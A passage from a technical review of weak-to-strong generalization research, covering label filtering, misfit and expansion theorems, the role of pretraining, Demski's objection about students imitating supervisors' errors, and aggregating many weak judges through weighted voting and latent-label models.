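|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 45% |

Selective training did best in every row, but only part of its advantage came from the selection. The student also learned from correct ARC labels, which the other methods did not use. In a control with the Qwen supervisor, Lang and colleagues gave the student this extra training but kept all the weak labels, and PGR was 64%, 33% and 30% on the three benchmarks. Letting the student skip weak labels, without the adjustment for similar items, raised PGR by 3 to 8 points, or less than one percentage point of accuracy on each benchmark.

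The student's ability to predict its own success also has limits. After training on ARC, when given one SciQ question it would get right and one it would get wrong, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figure was 48%, slightly below chance. Lang and colleagues see promising generalisation across tasks and difficulties, but the mathematics result suggests that the method could fail on the unfamiliar, harder tasks people want to use it for.

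Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, called a trust function, to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each of its answers is correct. They keep only the labels with the highest scores. In chess, the 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor solved 6.9% of puzzles, but 95% of the labels that the filter kept were correct. The 14-billion-parameter student trained on these labels solved 44.1%, compared with 38.1% after training on unfiltered weak labels. Combining the filter with bootstrapping raised the student's score to 48.2%.

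A student trained on the same number of randomly chosen puzzles with correct answers, which is usually treated as the ceiling, solved only about 40%. To find out why the filtered labels did better, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the few wrong moves with the official solutions. The student still solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter selected. The selected puzzles tended to be easier, but training on random puzzles of the same difficulty did not help a student of this size.

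Filtering gave weaker results elsewhere. In the OLMo2 family, the largest student solved 41.5% of chess puzzles when trained on filtered labels and 54.5% when trained on correct ones. On multiple-choice questions, the largest Qwen3 student already scored 86.0% without filtering, which left little room for improvement, and 87.1% with it.

The filter also has to be trained on correct labels. In chess, these came from the same collection of puzzles. For a real task that nobody can check, they would have to come from easier tasks. The closest test of this was in mathematics, where the filter was trained on one set of problems and then used to filter answers to harder ones. Only 69% of the labels it kept were correct, and the students' accuracy was 0.6 to 2.4 points higher than with unfiltered labels. The filter transferred poorly when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice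 questions to chess.

### Getting better answers from the supervisor

Most of these methods were built for short answers that are either right or wrong. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) applies the idea to open-ended requests, where the weak supervisor writes full replies and the student learns to write similar ones. The aim is for the student to learn what the supervisor gained from training on human or AI preferences without picking up its general weaknesses.

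The method uses two versions of the supervisor, one from before its preference training and one from after. It writes a reply word by word, and scores each possible next word by

$$(1-\gamma)\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}} + \gamma \log p_{\text{after}}$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The first term favours words that preference training made more likely. Suppose one word has a probability of 40% in both versions, while another rose from 10% to 30%. Ordinary generation favours the first word. With $\gamma$ at 0.3, the scores are −0.27 and 0.41, so the method prefers the second. It excludes words that the later version considers very unlikely, since a tiny probability can triple and still be a poor choice.

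The student first trains to reproduce the supervisor's replies. It then writes its own replies to the same requests, and a second round of training teaches it to prefer the supervisor's. This second round assumes that the supervisor's reply is better, so it makes the student worse at any kind of request where it already outperforms the supervisor.

In the tests, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters supervised one with 7 billion, and a Llama model with 3 billion supervised one with 8 billion. All four had already learned to follow instructions. The scores are averages over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a judge model compares replies with those of a reference model. The Qwen student's score rose from 35.2 to 52.7 after training, and the Llama student's from 26.5 to 41.6. Plain finetuning on the supervisor's ordinary replies gave only 35.9 for Qwen and 27.2 for Llama.

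Students trained with the confidence loss did far worse, scoring 25.3 and 16.0, well below the untrained students. The supervisor's replies may explain this more than the loss does. Plain finetuning on replies that the supervisor wrote before its preference training gave similar scores, 23.4 and 14.1, which suggests that the confidence-loss runs used the same poor replies.

A judge model's approval is weaker evidence than correct answers, and the experiment had no ceiling model for computing PGR. The fully trained students scored within one point of where they had started on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so the method increased the judge model's approval of their replies without making the replies more accurate. The gains were also larger when the supervisor and student were similar in size.

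## Why a student can be more accurate than its supervisor

A student that reproduces every weak label has a PGR of zero. To do better, it has to disagree with the supervisor mostly where the supervisor is wrong. Suppose the supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the student disagrees with it on 20. If the supervisor is wrong on 15 of those 20, the student gets 80 right. If the supervisor is wrong on only 5 of them, the student gets 60 right, even though it matches just as many weak labels.

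An explanation must show what stops the student from fitting the weak labels perfectly, and why the labels it fails to fit are mostly wrong. Researchers have proposed several factors that could limit the fit, including how the student represents its inputs, a short training run and a limited supply of labels. Most of the mathematics is about models far simpler than a language model.

### When disagreement equals improvement

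*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. The proof divides a model into two parts. The first, the representation, turns each input into a list of numbers and stays fixed after pretraining. The second is a simple function, usually a weighted sum, that turns those numbers into a prediction. Finetuning changes only this function. The task is to predict a quantity, such as how well a molecule dissolves in water, and the error is the average squared difference from the correct value.

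The misfit is the error that the student still makes on the weak labels after training. Writing $d$ for the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, the result is

$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le d(\text{weak}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{weak})$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

This holds if the student's representation lets it express the correct answers exactly, if training finds the best possible fit to unlimited weak labels, and if the functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set.

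Suppose a dataset lists the same molecule twice, in two different notations, and the molecule's true solubility score is 5. The supervisor treats the entries as different molecules and predicts 4 and 8. The student represents both entries identically, so it must give them the same score, and the best fit to 4 and 8 is 6. The supervisor's average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the misfit, the average squared difference between the student's and supervisor's predictions, is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The student's squared error is the difference between the two, 5 − 4 = 1.

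The general proof is geometric and treats each complete set of predictions as a point. The sets that the student can produce form a convex region, meaning one with no dents. The truth lies inside this region, and the supervisor's predictions usually lie outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor. From there, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth must form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step towards the truth would stay in the region and bring the student closer to the supervisor, but the student is already as close as it can get. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the side opposite the angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. Here that side joins the supervisor to the truth. Since error is the squared distance to the truth, the supervisor's error is at least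 the student's error plus the squared distance between the student and the supervisor.

The misfit in the theorem is the disagreement that remains after the student fits the supervisor's labels as closely as it can, so developers can't increase the gain by training the student badly. The theorem also guarantees no gain if the student can reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly, because the misfit is then zero. A guaranteed gain therefore requires a student that can express the truth but can't express the supervisor's mistakes.

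In experiments on artificial data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. They found broadly the same trend in predicting properties of molecules, marks for school essays and ratings of French public services. When they swapped the roles in the artificial tasks, so that an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer one, the student did worse than its supervisor by about the misfit.

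Cutting the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each produced the same reversal without a swap. With so little data, the smaller network learned the better representation, and the larger student lost accuracy by learning from it. A misfit of 0.12 can therefore accompany either a gain or a loss in accuracy. Telling which requires correct labels or some other reason to believe the student has the better representation.

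### How much of the theorem survives in practice

No real model can express the correct answers exactly. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for a student whose lowest achievable error is $\varepsilon$ instead of zero, but it adds a term that grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is much larger than $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. In the earlier example, the supervisor's error was 0.30 and the misfit was 0.12, so the student's error was guaranteed to be at most 0.18. Following the steps of their proof with unlimited labels, that maximum rises to 0.20 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, and to 0.42 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, which is worse than the supervisor's error. The student may still improve on the supervisor in the second case, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

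The molecule experiments show the effect of such extra terms. On Lipop, a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was 0.90 for one pair of models, while the student's real error was 1.07. On ESOL, which concerns solubility in water, the same difference was −0.89 for one pair, although a squared error can't be negative. Choosing the student with the lowest difference still picked the most accurate one on both datasets, though not on a third, FreeSolv. But calculating the difference requires the supervisor's true error, and so at least a sample of correct labels.

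Limited data adds another term, which shrinks only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so making it ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as many labels.

Convexity holds when developers train only the last layer of a network, but it generally fails when they finetune the whole network, as is common with language models. Charikar and colleagues tried adding three kinds of nonlinear step after the last layer, each of which breaks convexity. The student's gain still tracked its misfit, although adding these steps is a mild departure from convexity compared with changing billions of weights.

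The theorem also concerns squared error, whereas most weak-to-strong experiments ask models to choose between answers. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to cross-entropy, the usual loss for such tasks. The extended guarantee holds only if the student minimises the reversed KL divergence, so it does not cover ordinary finetuning.

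Mulgund and Pabbaraju also had to deal with convexity, because the average of two standard classifiers is generally not another standard classifier. Their student trains $k$ classifiers on the same representation and averages their outputs, which leaves an extra error term that shrinks as $k$ grows. In their experiments with 100 classifiers, the gain followed the misfit closely. But this gain is in cross-entropy, which a student can lower by becoming less confident in its wrong answers without correcting any of them.

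### How similar items correct each other

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) starts instead from the observation that a good student tends to give similar items the same answer. In its analysis, the supervisor may leave some items unlabelled. The paper distinguishes pseudo-label correction, where the student is more accurate than the weak labels on the labelled items, from coverage expansion, where the student also does well on the unlabelled ones.

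Their supervisor is a crude rule for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. Imagine fifteen negative reviews that all make roughly the same complaint:

- Eight call the film horrible, and the rule correctly labels them negative.
- Two say that it takes incredible patience to sit through, and the rule wrongly labels them positive.
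- Five use neither word and get no label.

A student that recognises all fifteen reviews as versions of one complaint will give them the same label. Choosing "negative" contradicts two weak labels and choosing "positive" contradicts eight, so training favours "negative". The student then correctly labels the two mislabelled reviews and the five unlabelled ones.

Another student might only count words. It could put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible", and ignore everything else. It would then match every weak label, including the two wrong ones, and have no basis for classifying the other five reviews. Both students train on the same labels, so the difference in their results comes entirely from the students themselves.

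Lang and colleagues make this precise by giving each item a neighbourhood, such as the set of its paraphrases. They then measure how well the correctly labelled items connect to the wrongly labelled ones, a property they call expansion. If the expansion $c$ is 0.8, then any large enough group containing half of the correctly labelled items has neighbours among at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The theorem needs this only for groups that the student could plausibly get right. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and that fits the weak labels reasonably well,

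$$\text{student error} \le \text{disagreement} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of weak labels that are wrong and "disagreement" is the share that the student contradicts. A more general version allows for a student that treats most neighbours alike but not all of them.

More disagreement weakens the guarantee here, unlike in the misfit theorem. The two results are compatible. If 11% of the weak labels are wrong, a perfect student disagrees with exactly those labels, and any further disagreement is the student's mistake.

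Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews from IMDb, using a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into lists of numbers. The rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered. With a measured expansion of 0.85 and a disagreement of 12%, the formula's limit on the student's error was 9%, and a tighter version's was 5%. The student got 4% wrong in the worst of five training runs. The rule mislabelled 33% of the positive reviews it covered, and the expansion was only 0.50. The formula's limit was 37%, and the student got 35% wrong, slightly worse than the rule. On reviews the rule didn't label, the student got 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones wrong, much better than guessing.

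These measurements support the theory but don't verify its assumptions. Finding the group with the worst expansion takes too much computation, so Lang and colleagues searched for it by training on many different samples, and may have missed worse groups. They also relied on language models to write the paraphrases.

In the invented example, the student learns the correct labels because they outnumber the wrong ones within a group of similar items. If the rule had mislabelled eight of the ten reviews, the student would have got the other two wrong as well. The same can happen when human supervisors consistently prefer long, polished answers. The most similar items then carry the same mistake, so the student has little basis for rejecting it.

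### Limits on accuracy and calibration

The results so far give conditions under which the student improves. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask how far a student can move from its supervisor in either direction. They measure error with KL divergence and derive the limit

$$\left|\text{student error} - \text{weak error}\right| \le C\sqrt{\text{disagreement}}$$

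where $C$ is a constant. This doesn't depend on convexity or on the student being able to express the truth, but it says nothing about whether the student gets better or worse. It does expose a conflict in the method. A large improvement requires a large disagreement, and training works to reduce disagreement. Cutting the disagreement to a quarter halves the largest possible improvement.

They derive a similar limit for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% chance of being correct, about 70% of them are. For yes-or-no questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy can differ between student and supervisor by at most $\sqrt{1 - e^{-D}}$, where $D$ is their disagreement in KL divergence. If $D$ is 0.02, the limit is about 14 percentage points. If the supervisor's confidence is off by 20 points on average,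 the student's would then be off by at least 6, however good its representation.

Yao and colleagues tested these ideas with GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of choosing the more harmless of two replies. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated. Longer training brought the students' accuracy and calibration closer to their supervisor's, and one student eventually became less accurate than its supervisor. Among the Pythia models, the supervisor was the least accurate but the best calibrated, so its students became better calibrated as they became less accurate. Better calibration therefore doesn't reliably show that a student is learning the right thing.

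### What pretraining contributes

Both the misfit theorem and the argument from similar items assume that the student already has a useful representation. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines where that representation comes from. In its mathematical model, the correct answer to each question depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space, which the student has to find. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the right one, with a typical correlation of about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. For the difficult tasks the paper considers, a student that starts from a random direction learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels.

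Pretraining gives the student a better start. They represent it with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction along which unlabelled data varies most. If that direction is close enough to the correct one, the student starts in a region where training pulls it towards the truth. The supervisor's errors pull it elsewhere. If $r$ is the student's distance from the truth, the pull towards the truth is at least

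$$\mu r^2 - \phi r$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly the task itself guides the student and $\phi$ limits how far the weak labels can misdirect it. The expression is positive as long as $r$ is greater than $\phi/\mu$. The student therefore improves at first and then stalls at a distance set by the quality of the labels. The proof only guarantees this region within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, depending on the function involved, but in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

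Yao and colleagues then tested real models saved at many points during pretraining, with 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. The tasks were to pick the more helpful or more harmless of two replies. Students based on roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia failed to beat their supervisor. Later versions did increasingly well until progress levelled off.

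Students also performed better when a simple linear classifier could more accurately read the relevant concept from the model's internal activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, the classifier's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' performance ($R^2 \approx 0.90$) and predicted it better than the model's pretraining loss did. This is not very surprising, because the students were themselves linear classifiers trained on the same kind of activations. The experiment shows that a poor representation prevents weak-to-strong generalisation, but a poor representation would also hurt a student trained on correct labels.

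The result is consistent with elicitation. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies elicitation in small networks, where the student's prior knowledge determines what it learns from the supervisor's labels.

### Improvement without pretraining

In some mathematical settings, a student can outperform its supervisor without pretraining. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyse two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The supervisor is a narrow network, the student is an infinitely wide one, and neither is pretrained. The student learns broad patterns in the weak labels quickly and fine detail slowly. Many of the supervisor's errors lie in the fine detail, so if training stops at the right time, the student has learned most of the task and few of the errors. If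 training continues indefinitely, the student's error becomes exactly equal to its supervisor's.

Even if training stops at the best time, the student's error can't fall below the square of the supervisor's, on a scale where a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 might produce a student with an error close to 0.01, but one with an error of 0.9 can't produce a student with an error below 0.81. A student can therefore learn almost nothing from a supervisor too small to capture the task at all. Tasks that mix simple and complex patterns can be harder still, because each part may need a different stopping time. These results hold for an approximation to the networks that closely matched simulations.

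Limiting the number of weak labels can have a similar effect to limiting training time. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) gave the student and supervisor the same capacity and training rule, and trained both until they fitted their data exactly. The student could still outperform its supervisor, but only with an intermediate number of weak labels. With too few, the student gets too little information about the task, and with too many it can reconstruct the supervisor's errors. They cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more weak labels eventually removed the student's advantage even though the student and supervisor differed greatly in capacity.

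More labels are not always harmful, though. When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more capacity than its supervisor, either the number of labels or the student's size could be the limiting factor. When the student's size was the limiting factor, extra labels only reduced random variation. The risk of harm is greatest when the student has plenty of both capacity and labels.

### Demski's objection

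Abram Demski (2025), in an essay also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, argues that the risk of the student imitating its supervisor's mistakes undermines the method in the long run. Weak labels are evidence about what the supervisor would say. A sufficiently capable student can work out how the supervisor produces its answers, mistakes included, and no other hypothesis will fit the labels better. Given enough weak labels, the student will therefore learn to imitate the supervisor.

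The theorems above support the core of this argument. As a student becomes able to express more functions, these will eventually include the supervisor's own. The best fit is then a perfect copy, so the misfit is zero and the guaranteed improvement disappears. In the film-review example, the argument from similar items also fails if the student is sensitive enough to wording to detect that the supervisor reacts to two particular words.

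Demski compares today's successes in weak-to-strong generalisation to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who only considers grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. This protection depends on the typos being hard to predict, so a student who could model the typesetter's habits would lose it.

A student can be somewhat more capable than its supervisor and still be unable to imitate it perfectly. Demski gives the example of a weak model that assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that a coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If the model generates each label separately, its labels will be a random mixture of heads and tails. A student that has learned both hypotheses still can't imitate this mixture unless it also has the hypothesis of a fair coin. Demski compares this to video-game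 emulators, which need much more computing power than the old consoles they reproduce.

A reader objected that a supervisor who is unsure between those two hypotheses should produce all heads or all tails. Demski partly anticipates this in footnotes that call the separate coin flips a drastic simplification of generating many independent texts. The objection weakens the example more than the conclusion. In most of the experiments described so far, the supervisor is a fixed network that gives the same answer to a given question every time, and a large enough student could in principle learn to reproduce those answers.

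Demski acknowledges that how soon students will come to mostly imitate their supervisors is an empirical question. In the original experiment, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, which so far is evidence against the objection. But those students trained on limited data, and the objection concerns what happens as both capability and data grow. Demski adds that imitation should be easier if the student's pretraining data contains a lot of text written by the weak model. Pretraining data already contains a lot of text written by humans, so this applies to human supervisors.

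Demski also doubts that the method can exceed human performance. If weak labels only elicit behaviour that the student saw in pretraining, the student can do no better than the best of that behaviour, which in many fields is that of top human experts. Going further would depend on how the network itself tends to generalise, which may differ from how humans do. This limit now looks too low as a general rule, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can teach a model things that nobody wrote down. It is more accurate to say that the student is limited by what it has learned, from any source, by the time it sees the weak labels. But skill at checkable problems does not ensure that the student has a good concept of honesty or of what a user wanted.

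### Soft updates with a limited total influence

Demski's proposed remedy is to treat weak labels as virtual evidence rather than as facts. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, learning that a statement is true raises its probability to 1. Virtual evidence only makes the statement more likely. For example, a weak label might double the odds of an answer from 2:1 (a probability of 67%) to 4:1 (80%). Labels that the supervisor is more likely to get right can have a larger effect.

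Softer updates on their own only delay imitation. Suppose a student starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of "give the correct answer" over "copy the supervisor", and each wrong label doubles the odds of copying. After seven wrong labels, the odds favour copying by 128 to 100. Demski therefore also wants to limit the total influence of the weak labels, however many there are, by making each new one count for less. If the first wrong label multiplies the odds of copying by 2, the next by $2^{1/2}$, the next by $2^{1/4}$ and so on, the combined factor never exceeds 4, so the student still favours the correct answer by at least 25 to 1.

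Existing training methods already partly resemble Demski's proposal. Stopping early limits the total influence of the weak labels, and the learning rate, which sets how far the model's weights move at each step, acts somewhat like the strength of an update. Demski makes the limit an explicit goal, whereas the usual training objective rewards imitation of the weak labels and works only because the student doesn't fully imitate them.

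However, the proposal's limit on how much weak labels can mislead the student also limits how much the student can learn from them. If the student starts with odds of 100 to 1 against the supervisor's intended concept, labels with a combined factor of 4 still leave the odds at 25 to 1 against. Developers would have to decide in advance how much the supervisor should influence the student, and the essay offers no way to calculate that.

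Demski acknowledges that the essay doesn't define the "amount" of evidence in a label and that, for lack of time, it leaves the formal details incomplete. It includes no experiment. Demski also says that the idea offers no additional hope for superhuman performance or for situations unlike the training data, and that some of the patterns a student learns from weak labels may be wrong. Limiting the number of effective labels gives little protection against learning wrong patterns, because a supervisor who consistently prefers long answers reveals that preference in the first few labels.

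## Replacing one supervisor with many zero-shot judgements

Weak-to-strong training depends on a student that already knows more than its supervisor. Another way to work around a weak supervisor is to combine many quick judgements of the same item, in the hope that their mistakes fall on different items and cancel out. Here, "weak" describes a single judgement, such as a model's immediate reply to "which of these two answers is correct?", and "strong" describes the combined result.

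### A stronger verdict instead of a stronger student

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, come closest to stating this reading outright. They ask whether several AI forecasters can together match or beat a forecaster that is better than any of them, and call this weak-to-strong aggregation. They scored each forecaster by the average squared difference between its probabilities for real events and what happened, and compared 70 forecasters in 16 groups. In 11 groups, the weighted average of at least one pair of weaker forecasters did better than the best single forecaster. Each group contained about 70 pairs on average, so this doesn't mean that any two weaker models would do. Adding more models did not consistently help.

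Anthropic also uses the term broadly in its study of automated researchers, which covers ways of eliciting a strong model's capabilities "with or without leveraging generalization", including a highly optimised zero-shot prompt. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the student but replaces its one supervisor with an ensemble of weak models.

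Many researchers use this approach without presenting it as a new meaning of "weak-to-strong". In *SIGMA* (2026), a model checks its own reply against each section of a written specification, and the average of these yes-or-no verdicts becomes part of its training reward. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, have several models score each candidate answer, as peer reviewers would, and then combine the scores. Programs can also serve as judges. Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o write 52 short programs that score answers on qualities such as structure, readability and factual accuracy. *CARE* (2026) places such work in an older tradition called weak supervision, which treats every prompt or model as one noisy rule for labelling data.

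In weak-to-strong training, a student improves on its labels by drawing on what it learned in pretraining. Combining verdicts instead improves on single verdicts because the judges err on different items, so the judges can be smaller than the model they assess, or copies of it. But combining verdicts can't supply knowledge that all the judges lack. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested how well eight zero-shot judges predicted people's preferences between AI replies that contained advertising. Their majority vote was less accurate than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, because that model had learned something about people's taste in advertising that voting could not make up for.

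Training a model on the combined verdicts is optional. Huang and colleagues suggest using theirs either to evaluate answers directly or as labels for a small reward model that may generalise beyond the programs. Demski describes weak-to-strong training as similar to iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but without the amplification step. Combining judgements is a simple way to amplify a weak judge, and training a student on the combined judgements is the distillation step.

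### An early comparison with prompting

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with finetuning in the original experiment, but did not pool the prompted answers. They used seven of the language benchmarks and began with correct labels. The prompts were either zero-shot or included five worked examples (5-shot). Both kinds did poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply at larger ones. For the largest models, 5-shot prompting was competitive with finetuning on many tasks.

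Burns and colleagues then replaced the answers in the five examples with a weak supervisor's labels. Accuracy fell, and it was higher with stronger supervisors, much as in finetuning. Small students did worse with these prompts than with plain finetuning on weak labels, but the largest did about as well or better, even though the prompts contained only five examples, some of them possibly wrong. This suggests that large models used the labels mainly to identify the task. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally did best.

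These results may overstate how well prompting works compared with finetuning. The pretraining data probably contained similar questions, and Burns and colleagues suspect that this helps prompting more. They also suggested checking whether a model's answers to many different prompts are consistent. Later work developed this idea into a search for coherent labels.

### Majority voting and Condorcet's conditions

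Suppose eleven judges each pick the better of two answers 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.753$$

A majority vote of three such judges would be right 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 would be right 98% of the time. Accuracy rises more slowly with weaker judges. Eleven judges who are each right 55% of the time reach only 63%.

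The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. In its basic form, Condorcet's jury theorem applies when

- there are two possible answers, one of them correct;
- every judge has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half;
- the judges' votes are independent, given the correct answer.

If the judges err independently and each is right more than half the time, adding two judges to an odd-sized panel always makes its majority vote more accurate, and the accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding two judges makes the vote less accurate, and the accuracy approaches 0%. For example, when eleven judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 25% of the time.

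*STRIVE* (2026), which tests how well language models judge plausibility, gives an example of this. It tried majority voting with five evaluators that had done badly on a set of 30 items. The best evaluator was right on 47% of the items, but the majority vote was right on only 33%. *STRIVE* attributes its panels' failure to shared errors, but voting would be expected to make evaluators this inaccurate do worse even if their errors were independent.

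Independence requires that, once the correct answer is fixed, learning that one judge got an item wrong doesn't make it any more likely that another did. Eleven runs of one model on one prompt clearly break this condition even though they don't confer, because a question that misleads one run will probably mislead the others. Using different models helps only if different questions mislead them.

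### Weighting judges by their reliability

Counting every vote equally can make a panel less accurate than its best judge. Suppose three independent judges are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right (0.324), if the best judge and exactly one of the others are right (0.432), or if only the two weaker judges are right (0.036). The total is 0.792, which is lower than the 0.9 from following the best judge alone.

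The right weights follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose answers $a$ and $b$ are equally likely before anyone votes, and judge $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whichever answer is correct. A vote for $a$ by this judge is $p_i/(1-p_i)$ times as likely if $a$ is correct as if $b$ is. Independence allows these ratios to be multiplied together, so the odds that $a$ is correct are

$$\prod_{i \text{ votes } a} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \; \times \prod_{i \text{ votes } b} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

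Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote:

$$\log \text{odds}(a) = \sum_i v_i w_i, \qquad w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where $v_i$ is +1 for a vote for $a$ and −1 for a vote for $b$. Choosing $a$ when the sum is positive means always choosing the answer that is more likely to be correct, so no other way of counting the same votes can be right more often under these assumptions.

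The three judges' weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker judges can't outvote the best one, so the weighted vote follows the best judge and is right 90% of the time. It would take six judges at 60%, all in agreement, to overrule it. If the two weaker judges were right 80% of the time, each would have a weight of 1.39. Together they could outvote the best judge, and the panel would be right 92.8% of the time. A judge at 50% has a weight of zero. One at 40% has a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

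Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, use a version of this rule for more than two answers. If there are $m$ wrong answers and a mistaken judge is equally likely to choose any of them, the weight is $\log(m\,p_i/(1-p_i))$. On questions with four options, a judge who is right 40% of the time has a positive weight of 0.69, because guessing is right only 25% of the time. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, criticise majority voting for ignoring such differences between models, and report better results with weighted rules.

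Voting also discards each judge's confidence. Suppose one judge gives answer X a probability of 55% and answer Z 45%, while another gives answer Y 55% and Z 45%. Neither would vote for Z, so Z cannot win however their votes are weighted. But adding their probabilities gives Z 0.90, against 0.55 each for X and Y. On a benchmark of 1,560 questions, Rozza and colleagues found that using the judges' full distributions improved on majority voting by 8.4 percentage points. Weighting the judges added another 5.5 points.

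Judges' stated probabilities can also be combined by taking a weighted sum of their log-odds, which is one of the rules Peng and colleagues test. Suppose two forecasters each give an event a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the event was as likely as not before either saw any evidence. If they relied on separate evidence, each forecast should get full weight, and adding the log-odds multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If both read the same news story, the second forecast adds nothing, so each should get a weight of one half, which keeps the probability at 80%. Peng and colleagues learn the weights from questions whose outcomes they know, so the weights can reflect overlap in the forecasters' evidence as well as their accuracy.

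### Estimating reliability without correct answers

Setting the weights requires an estimate of each judge's accuracy, which normally means testing the judges on questions with known answers. A latent-label model instead estimates the judges' accuracy and the unknown answers together from the pattern of votes.

Three independent judges are enough to show how this is possible. On yes-or-no questions, write $a_i = 2p_i - 1$, so that a judge who guesses has an $a_i$ of 0 and a perfect judge has an $a_i$ of 1. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong:

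$$P(\text{agree}) = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j) = \frac{1 + a_i a_j}{2}$$

The judges at 90%, 60% and 60% have $a_1 = 0.8$, $a_2 = 0.2$ and $a_3 = 0.2$. The best judge agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, and those two agree with each other on 52%. From these agreement rates alone, one can calculate that $a_1a_2 = 0.16$, $a_1a_3 = 0.16$ and $a_2a_3 = 0.04$. Then $a_1^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$, so $a_1$ is 0.8 and the first judge is right 90% of the time.

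However, $a_1$ could also be −0.8. Judges who were right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time would produce the same agreement rates, so with two possible answers we have to assume that the judges are generally better than chance. Rozza and colleagues prove that their model has no such ambiguity with a fixed set of three or more answers, as long as at least three judges are not at chance level. The method also needs many votes. With 1,000 questions, an agreement rate typically varies by about 1.6 points by chance, and the agreement rate between the two weaker judges is only 2 points above 50%.

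Dawid and Skene published the standard latent-label model in 1979, with doctors' conflicting assessments of the same patients in mind. It gives each judge a separate error rate for each correct answer, so it can represent a judge who answers "yes" too often. They fitted it by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between using the current error rates to estimate how probable each answer is and using those probabilities to update the error rates.

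The table below uses invented data to show one round of the simpler version that Rozza and colleagues use, in which each judge has a single reliability. Four judges answer five questions, and the starting probability for each question is its share of "yes" votes.

| Question | A | B | C | D | Starting probability of "yes" | After one round |
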